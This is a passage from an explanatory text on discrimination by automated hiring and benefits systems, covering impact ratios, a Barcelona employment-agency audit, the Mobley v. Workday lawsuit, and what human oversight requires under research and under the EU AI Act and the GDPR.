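Discrimination law does not cover every unfair criterion. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most statutes protect only listed characteristics, such as skin colour. If a model sorts people into new categories that do not correlate with any of these characteristics, people in a disadvantaged category may have no discrimination claim, however arbitrary the category is.

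### The impact ratio

Suppose a screening tool assesses 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It selects 300 from group A and 200 from group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 20%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group B, it is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. All 1,500 rejected applicants scored below the same cut-off, and a reviewer who sees the rejections one at a time may never notice the difference between the groups.

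The usual American benchmark is the "four-fifths rule" from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* explains that a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Four fifths of 30% is 24%, so the tool would have had to select 240 people from group B to reach the benchmark.

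A ratio of 0.67 does not prove that the tool discriminates unlawfully. If the tool had selected three of ten applicants from group A and two of ten from group B, the ratio would be the same, but a single decision would account for the difference. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap is about five standard deviations, or about five times the typical random fluctuation, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

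The groups may also differ in something the job requires. Suppose 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B have a driving licence, and the tool selects half of the licence holders in each group. It again selects 300 and 200 people, but the impact ratio among licence holders is 1. For a delivery driver's job, that would probably settle the matter in the employer's favour. For an office job, the employer would need to justify the licence requirement itself. An investigator can therefore use the ratio to decide where to look, but the legal dispute is mostly about what explains it.

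The ratio also depends on who is counted. If an off-putting advertisement had discouraged 400 of the unsuccessful group B applicants from applying, the tool would have selected 200 out of 600, or 33%. The disparity would disappear from the figures, although the same 200 people would go forward. A ratio above 0.8 therefore does not clear an employer. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

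### An audit of a public employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers who send it vacancies. An analyst translates the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the profiles it returns and draws up a shortlist. The platform therefore provides decision support, and a person is involved in every case. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The audit followed candidates through the stages of the process and compared results by sex, age, education and origin, and by the salary and hours of the job.

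Overall, the results for men and women looked equal. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal once the audit separated the types of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
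| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women therefore did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, but worse for jobs with better pay or longer hours. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio for women was 0.77. The vacancies that analysts matched to women also had a lower average minimum salary, €16,492 against €17,639 for men, and the average was lower for women in 15 of 20 sectors.

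Avoiding overqualified candidates may have disadvantaged women even if nobody considered their sex. Candidates with higher qualifications were shortlisted at rates 40% to 42% below those of high school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level and employers or analysts avoided overqualified people. Women made up 58% to 62% of several of the higher qualification categories, but only 37% of candidates whose highest qualification was a secondary certificate.

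Results for smaller groups are less certain. Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of entries for non-binary candidates and 11.89% of those for men, a ratio of 0.295, but there were only 285 non-binary entries. Compared with Spanish candidates, the ratio was 0.565 for candidates from other EU countries and 0.631 for those from outside the EU. The audit could not check whether language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications explained these differences. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were missing from the data. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

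Galdón-Clavell treats 0.80 as a benchmark, not a legal finding, and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number. She also acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the differences come from the candidates, the platform or the analysts. The dataset had no information on skills or work experience, and 24% of the records did not give a gender. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded which filters they used. Some of the disparities could therefore reflect direct discrimination by analysts rather than neutral criteria. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat entries as independent even though one person can appear in many.

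The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink a gap in percentage points. But if the two groups were about the same size, the impact ratio (the lower group's rate divided by the higher group's) rose from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9, so the falling rate does not fully explain the narrower gap. The reason for the improvement is unknown.

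### The US federal retreat

The US federal government has largely stopped enforcing the law on disparate impact. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered all agencies to give low priority to enforcing statutes and regulations that include disparate-impact liability, and to reassess pending cases that relied on it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The executive order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, describes the principle at stake as "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes".

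The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, later asked the Justice Department whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency applied them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered on 9 June that they were not. In the department's view, the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race.

Fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit can lead an employer to discriminate. In 2004 the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better and the city feared such a lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates. But Title VII does not require equal outcomes, and an employer that can show its test is job-related may keep it. The pressure to equalize outcomes is greatest on employers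 that have never checked whether their criteria predict good work, and their criteria most need checking.

The EEOC has since begun to withdraw its guidance. The law firm Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) reports that the agency's commissioners voted on 28 October 2026 to rescind the guidance on criminal records. Earlier that month the agency sent a final rule to the White House for review that would remove the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review article on the final rule gives January 2027 as the planned effective date. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep data on selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and impact ratios cannot be calculated without that data.

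These changes affect enforcement and guidance, but Title VII remains in force. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and fourteen state attorneys general have issued joint guidance affirming that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable. New Jersey has adopted rules that address automated hiring tools, and Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. A deployer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 might therefore face no action from a federal agency, but could still face a private lawsuit or a state investigation. In the EU, the deployer would have to justify the tool's criteria if an applicant made a plausible case of discrimination.

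### Mobley v. Workday

The largest private lawsuit to test these rules is against Workday, a California company whose personnel software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. The EEOC supported Mobley at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

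Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications and not protected traits such as race, age or disability. This would be a good answer to a claim of direct discrimination, but a disparate-impact claim is about the effects of neutral criteria. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that on 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment.

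A Workday spokesperson told ITPro in *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers keep full control of hiring and that the tools are "designed with human oversight at their core". Judge Lin addressed a similar argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025). She considered it enough at that stage that Workday's system allegedly scored, sorted, ranked or screened applicants, however much weight each employer gave to the results. An applicant with a worse score is at a disadvantage even if a recruiter makes the final decision.

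The order let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. The standard for allowing this was low, and Lin did not decide whether the software discriminates. The plaintiffs must still show a significant disparate impact, identify a specific practice and prove that it caused the disparity.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of people. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that, in the plaintiffs' statistics, rejection rates for Black applicants differed from the expected outcome by more than 18 standard deviations, and those for women by more than 15. These figures practically rule out chance, but they do not show how large the disparity is, because the same disparity spans more standard deviations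 when there are more applicants. With a million applicants in each group and selection rates around 30%, a gap of 18 standard deviations would be just over one percentage point, and the impact ratio would be about 0.96.

The plaintiffs also point out that many rejections arrived soon after the application, often at night or at weekends. This suggests automation, although an employer could schedule messages about decisions that a recruiter had already made.

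On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse to certify the classes and to break up the age group, so that its members would have to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. The three features at issue compare a CV with the job posting, rate how well an application fits, and search for past applicants. Two companies built them, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that the features ever assessed most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages.

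According to Workday, the plaintiffs also described being rejected or getting no reply both from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants over 40 fared equally badly without the features, the features would be hard to blame. Testing this would require comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or get no reply. The missing age data would make that comparison difficult. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

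## What human oversight is and why it is expected to help

Workday says it designed its hiring tools with human oversight at their core. That could mean that a recruiter reads every application before rejecting it, that an engineer compares rejection rates once a quarter, or that someone answers complaints. Each arrangement can catch problems that the others miss, so people learn little from a promise of oversight until the organisation explains who checks what, and when.

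### Forms of human oversight

People can examine a system before deployment, check an output before it takes effect, or reconsider the result afterwards. At each stage they can look at one case or at the system's pattern of results. A benefits agency might do all of the following:

| Stage | One case | Pattern of results |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Officials work out how the system would treat an invented claimant who holds funeral money for relatives | Analysts run the system on last year's claims and compare refusal rates between groups |
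| Before an output takes effect | A reviewer reads a proposed refusal and can stop it | A manager holds back a batch with twice as many refusals as usual |
| Afterwards | An official reconsiders a refusal when the claimant complains | Auditors compare a year's refusals by sex, age and origin |

If the woman with the funeral money were wrongly refused, the error would disappear in an average over millions of claims, so someone has to look at her case to find it. By contrast, the effect of 7.30 a.m. appointments on single parents shows up only in the totals.

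The European Data Protection Supervisor considers checks most important before an output takes effect, since a reviewer can still prevent the harm. EU laws also provide for people to step in later. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, distinguishes oversight (supervising a system) from intervention (stepping in when an automated decision goes wrong) and review (reconsidering a decision after a complaint). For instance, an online platform may remove posts automatically but must involve qualified staff when users complain.

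Another common set of terms describes where the person stands in relation to the "loop" of repeated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a person in the loop approves each decision. This gives the most control, but it is slow and becomes rubber-stamping when too many cases arrive. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in only for exceptions, which saves time, but the person's attention fades. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance, and so learns of harm to individuals late. An organisation can combine these forms according to the stakes, for example by requiring individual approval only above a certain sum or for vulnerable people. When AI agents carry out long tasks on their own, nobody can approve every step, so later review depends on a good record of what the agent did.

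### What makes oversight meaningful or effective

Laws and guidelines often require oversight to be "meaningful" or "effective". In its 2025 paper, the EDPS calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a "symbolic gesture". It calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", in particular by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions more reliable and accountable. On these definitions, a deployer that wants to show its oversight works needs some evidence that outcomes are better with the reviewer than without, and a job description or an override button is not enough.

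These definitions describe a result and leave open how to achieve it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what a reviewer needs in order to reduce risks, and arrived at four conditions:

- Power to intervene: the reviewer can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", as does a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections by default.
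- Access to relevant information: the reviewer knows enough about the system, the situation and the likely effects of stepping in. This can include knowledge of social or cultural norms.
- Self-control: the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce risks and gives due weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other conditions and use the power to push down applicants of colour.

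The EDPS adopts this list but replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system when appropriate. It observes that reviewers may hesitate to override the system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. Even an alert, well-rested reviewer can lack agency, and only the employer can do much about that.

Employers also influence overseers' intentions, so a check can fail even when the staff doing it wish no one harm. According to the EDPS, staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded volume over accuracy.

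Sterz and colleagues hold that reviewers are effective if and only if they meet all four conditions, while the EDPS calls the conditions necessary. The EDPS's weaker claim is safer, because a capable and well-meaning reviewer can still misjudge a hard case. Sterz and colleagues do treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and the level they require depends on the context. They also argue that power, information and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the result. An employer that withholds one of these therefore has little justification for blaming the reviewer.

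### The conditions applied to hiring

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) work through an example in which job applicants record video answers to interview questions. One part of an AI system transcribes the answers. Another, trained on the responses of 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the score to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, but is free to ignore it.

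Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and this can lower their scores. If the employer knows this and still uses the scores, the low scores are a result of the system's design, like the South African refusals based on outdated records.

Three groups of people oversee the system. The hiring manager checks whether the score is suitable for each applicant, using a tool that warns of bad audio and transcription errors. A technician watches a dashboard of performance and fairness measures across all applicants. Compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. Gaube and colleagues call these real-time, systemic and compliance oversight.

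The hiring manager can intervene by disregarding a score and assessing the applicant herself. Only the technician and the compliance officers can stop the scoring system.

Access to information is more uneven. The manager's tool warns her about a bad recording, but it would not warn her if the transcript were perfect and the model had learned to prefer long answers because past successful applicants gave them. She might notice this preference by watching the video of a well-qualified applicant who gave short answers and got a low score, but she could not tell from one video whether it puts a whole group at a disadvantage. The technician could tell if the dashboard compares the right groups, but may know too little about the job to judge whether long answers matter.

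The manager's agency depends on her workload. Her group leader holds her accountable for filling posts quickly, and Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that she could miss unsuitable scores when she has many applicants and limited time.

Someone who both uses an AI system and oversees it may have conflicting intentions. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar conflict, in which a human resources manager has to reduce unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. The manager cannot do both if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. Assigning the duties to different people would ease the conflict, but each might leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with two designated overseers when they documented the roles in their hiring case.

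### The argument for relying on a reviewer

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three reasons in the literature for expecting human oversight to make decisions fairer. A person can correct errors and bias, can take responsibility for the result in a way that a machine cannot, and can respond to individual circumstances with empathy. In one of their examples, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student is caring for siblings, and extends a deadline instead of applying a fixed standard.

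Accountability could have some value even if the reviewer never changed a decision. The hope of better outcomes depends on a longer argument, which policies rarely spell out:

1. Designers cannot foresee every unacceptable outcome.
2. A reviewer can notice such an outcome.
3. The reviewer has the power to change it.
4. Reviewers correct more outcomes than they spoil.
5. Someone else catches what the reviewers miss.

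Designers almost certainly cannot foresee everything, for the reasons Aristotle and Hart gave. But this supports individual review only to the extent that the harmful outcomes were unforeseen. Officials already had warnings about both Robodebt's averaging and SASSA's bank check. An organisation that knows about a defect should change the design instead of asking reviewers to correct the results one at a time.

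A reviewer can notice an unacceptable outcome only if the case reaches them. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases, since it may be unable to recognise them. The reviewer then needs evidence of the problem. Gaube and colleagues break this down into whether the relevant information is available, whether the reviewer detects it, and whether they interpret it correctly. A bank statement showing the funeral deposits lacks the relevant information, because it does not record what the money was for. The reviewer also needs a standard other than the system's specification, because someone who checks only whether the deposits exceeded R624 will confirm the refusal.

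To change an outcome, a reviewer needs a working control, enough time to use it and the employer's permission. The reviewer may also need legal discretion. If a valid regulation leaves no room for exceptions, a reviewer who thinks a refusal is unjust cannot lawfully reverse it and can only report the problem to someone with authority over the rule. Even a reviewer who has discretion in principle may have very little. Australian assessors, for example, can override a home care classification only in predefined circumstances.

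Whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong decisions (20) but also reverses 3% of the 950 right ones (about 29) leaves about 59 wrong decisions instead of 50. If the reviewer reversed only 1% of the right decisions, about 40 would be wrong.

More generally, let *w* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right decisions that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *w* × *c* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *s*. In the example, the reviewer can spoil at most 2.1% of the right decisions. A more accurate system needs a more careful reviewer. If the system made only 10 mistakes in 1,000, the limit would be 0.4%.

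This calculation counts all mistakes equally. Losing a month's income is usually worse for a claimant than one undeserved payment is for the state, so a reviewer who wrongly reverses some refusals may still do more good than harm. An agency can account for this by weighting each kind of mistake, but it then has to justify the weights.

In the example, the reviewer also misses 30 wrong decisions. If half of the people affected appeal and two thirds of the appeals succeed, 10 more people get a correct decision and 20 do not. Later checks can achieve this much only if they differ from the first one. A claimant who explains her situation badly may fail to convince the reviewer and then fail to write a convincing appeal. A later check that relies on the same file and the same reading of the law tends to repeat the mistake, as happened for years in the Dutch childcare benefits affair.

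Review can do some good even if nobody catches what the reviewers miss. But an organisation that relies mainly on review and has no further check has to accept that some unacceptable outcomes will go uncorrected.

### Green's objection

According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), policymakers mostly take a reviewer's abilities for granted. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" narrowly, to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

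Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Green argues that many of the most controversial government systems already involve a person, so the restrictions do not apply to them. An agency can also avoid them by adding a person who approves everything. Many of the laws let an affected person ask for human intervention after a fully automated decision, but this puts the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may not know they have this right.

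Fourteen documents emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Green replies that people do not necessarily use discretion well. He cites research in which people deferred to incorrect advice, and other research in which they rejected good advice or applied their own biases when departing from advice.

The remaining seven policies require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. They suggest that the reviewer should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand it and should consider all relevant information. Green argues that freedom to disagree is already common and has not helped much, that explanations can make people trust bad recommendations more, and that over-reliance persists even after training. He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies requires.

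Green gives a structural reason to expect this, drawing on an observation the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well, even though judging a prediction can be harder than making one.

If reviewers cannot protect people, requiring them may do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning contradictory, because the score can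 improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

Oversight also lets organisations take credit for a system and pass the blame to staff. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that sorts jobseekers, but when critics objected, it described the result as only a "second opinion" that staff would check. After police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because they had chosen to use the system.

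This concern would remain even with better reviewers. Green argues that some systems are unjust even when they are accurate, and that competent oversight would make it harder to argue against using them at all. He would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm publicly, provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before using it.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that careful review takes up the staff time and expertise that organisations hoped to save by adopting AI. A person can oversee a narrow tool by checking whether its output makes sense in the wider context. But a general-purpose model may do the analysis itself, for example by reading a case file and summarising what matters. To check what the summary left out, the reviewer would have to read the file, which would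 take up most of the time saved.

### Replies to Green

One reply is that nobody should expect a reviewer to provide all the protection. The EDPS describes human oversight as one of several complementary measures, and Gaube and colleagues state that it cannot address every risk. A reviewer who catches a third of the wrongful refusals would be a poor safeguard alone but could usefully add to good design, audits and appeals. This answers the claim that oversight is worthless, provided reviewers do not overturn too many correct decisions. It does less to answer the worry about false security, because the EDPS warns that organisations may neglect testing when they expect people to catch the mistakes. In that case, adding a reviewer weakens the other measures.

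Another reply is that without a reviewer, nobody can make an exception. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule fits the person concerned. They should first rule out that the person is an exception, taking more care when the possible harm is greater. SASSA's automated bank check had no way to identify exceptions.

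Green's evidence applies less directly to such cases. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the algorithm may be more accurate than the person checking it. The reviewer of a grant refusal does not have to predict better than the program and may only need to ask the applicant what the deposits were for. When an algorithm omits something important, Green recommends changing it or no longer using it, but that works only for omissions that somebody has identified.

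Green also rejects removing human oversight and leaving algorithms to decide alone. He wants people to decide without an algorithm when the decision requires much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. His remaining disagreement with Sterz and colleagues is largely about the burden of proof. They warn against dismissing oversight before it is clear what effective oversight requires, while Green would presume that oversight is ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. A regulator could accept much of both positions by requiring access to a human reviewer in exceptional cases but refusing to count that reviewer as a reason to approve an otherwise unacceptable system.

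### Value apart from accuracy

The arguments so far treat human review as a way to improve outcomes. Another view is that a human decision can matter even when it doesn't change the outcome. *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, connects an emerging right not to be subject to important automated decisions with concerns about dehumanisation and dignity.

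Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* bases the philosophical case for human oversight on relationships that carry duties, such as those of a doctor to a patient or a judge to a defendant. She argues that dignity requires people in these roles to treat the other person as someone whose life matters, which philosophers call recognition respect. When a court imposes a life sentence or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, respect requires that someone who appreciates what is at stake makes the decision and communicates it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. A patient refused by an AI system is denied this respect, even if every expert agrees with the refusal. The people who hand over such decisions also lose, because they stop exercising their own judgement and responsibility.

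The value of being heard fits this view. If an official listens to the woman with the funeral money but doesn't believe her and still refuses the grant, the outcome is the same as before, but the woman has had a chance to present herself as more than a bank balance. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* similarly links dignity to respect for a person's individuality, which does not require a decision in the person's favour. It concedes that a right to dignity is too abstract to apply to data-driven decisions without further detail.

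A human decision can be as disrespectful as an automated one. A reviewer who confirms a refusal in ten seconds has not borne any moral weight, and the signature may mislead the claimant into thinking that someone considered her case. This does not defeat Susienka's argument, because she calls for real attention and not just a human name on the letter. Such attention takes a lot of staff time, and she limits her conclusion to at least some high-stakes decisions, which the public should help to identify.

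The choice is harder if people make more mistakes than the system. Suppose human decisions would wrongly deny treatment to 50 more patients a year than the system would. A respectful process is unlikely to console those patients, and the others might reasonably prefer the more accurate one. Dignity can justify some extra cost, and perhaps a small loss of accuracy, but the argument weakens quickly as the number of wrongful refusals grows.

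Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further, concluding that the right has failed on every ground offered for it, from accuracy to dignity. He proposes protecting human agency instead, by involving people before, after and above the loop as well as in it. For the South African grant, this could mean that claimants help define "income" before the checks begin and that an official hears a claimant's explanation after a refusal, neither of which would require anyone to approve 8 million payments a month.

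## What the law requires of human reviewers

A law on automated decisions can require that the decisions be correct or that a competent person be able to correct them. An agency that wrongly refuses the woman with the funeral money has broken the rule that entitles her to the grant. But it may have complied with a rule about human oversight if it had appointed a trained official with the power to stop the refusal. Recent legislation on automated decisions mostly regulates the reviewer and leaves the result to other law, such as social security or discrimination law.

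### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that generally count as high-risk, including recruiting and managing workers, assessing eligibility for public benefits and scoring creditworthiness. Annex I concerns AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under paragraph 2 of the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that arise when a system is used "in accordance with its intended purpose" or misused in foreseeable ways. The legislators therefore expected that a system could do harm while working as designed. They considered oversight particularly important for risks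 that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on training data, documentation and accuracy.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a video interview tool might build in a warning about poor recordings and tell employers to have a second recruiter watch a sample of rejected applicants' interviews.

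Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable reviewers to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output and neglect evidence against it
- interpret the output correctly
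- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14's examples of what to monitor for are mostly malfunctions. A reviewer who looked for anomalies in the South African bank check would have found few, because the agency expected it to refuse people with deposits above R624. Knowing the system's limitations would have helped more, if the provider had listed among them that the check cannot tell income from money held for others. To act on that knowledge in a single case, the reviewer needs the power to disregard or reverse the output. Article 14 requires this power but does not specify when or by what standard the reviewer should use it.

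A provider could therefore satisfy the list even if the deployer's reviewers confirmed every wrongful refusal. But paragraph 1 requires *effective* oversight, and a system whose reviewers never catch anything arguably fails that requirement. This objection would succeed under the EDPS's definition, which says that effective oversight has a positive impact on outcomes. It is harder to support from Article 14 alone, which describes reducing risk as an aim. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duty does not apply yet.

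Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 has no similar rule for an agency that stops a benefit on an AI system's recommendation.

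Some of the systems in earlier sections would probably fall outside the Act. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output, and one of the recitals excludes programs that only execute rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and the South African bank check look like such programs. But systems without machine learning can still qualify as AI, since a list of technologies that the EU added to the Act in 2026 includes expert and knowledge-based systems.

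The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose or the area in which the deployer uses it. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter can therefore be high-risk even if the recruiter makes every decision.

### The deployer's duties

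Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Deployers may organise their own resources and activities when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

These requirements partly match the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Authority corresponds to the power to intervene, while competence and training help a reviewer understand the relevant information. "Support" could include enough time per case, but Article 26 does not mention time or workload. It also omits their condition that reviewers have fitting intentions, so an employer that pays reviewers per case closed does not clearly violate it.

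Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. An authority that fed an AI system unemployment records it knew to be outdated would have difficulty showing that it had met this duty. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers must also tell applicants and claimants that they are subject to such a system, even if it only helps a person decide.

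Paragraph 5 comes closest to a duty about outcomes. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when staff follow the instructions, must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system. This directly covers outcomes that result from a system's design. If an employer discovers that its screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 for women and that the criterion responsible has nothing to do with the job, it would have to stop using the tool, not just reverse a few rejections.

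However, the duty depends on what the deployer notices. An employer that never compares the results for men and women may never have reason to suspect a problem, unless the provider's instructions tell it to make the comparison. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under the amendments, this permission does not oblige them to look for bias. Some deployers must separately assess the impact on fundamental rights, which may fill part of the gap.

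### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), one of several "omnibus" laws meant to simplify EU rules, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory authorities.

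The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened a related provision on "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge that staff need to deal with AI. The original Act required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose reviewers with the necessary competence, so the change matters most for other systems.

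If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without its users having to appoint a reviewer under Article 26. The length of the exemption will depend on which updates count as significant, and vendors that often retrain their models may lose it early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

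A claimant whom an AI system wrongly refuses in 2026 therefore cannot yet rely on either article, and has to look to older law.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, covers both AI and simpler programs that process personal data. Article 22 concerns decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's recitals give rejecting a job application online as an example of a significant effect, even though it may not change the applicant's legal position.

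Article 22 describes a right not to be subject to such decisions. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that it works as a general prohibition, so a person has to review the result before it becomes final. An organisation can do without this review in three situations:

1. The automated decision is necessary for a contract with the affected person.
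2. The person has explicitly consented.
3. EU or national law authorises the decision.

When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, the affected person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. A statute that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. A European benefits agency could automate refusals if its parliament passed a statute allowing this, but the statute would have to protect claimants, for example by letting the woman explain her deposits to an official.

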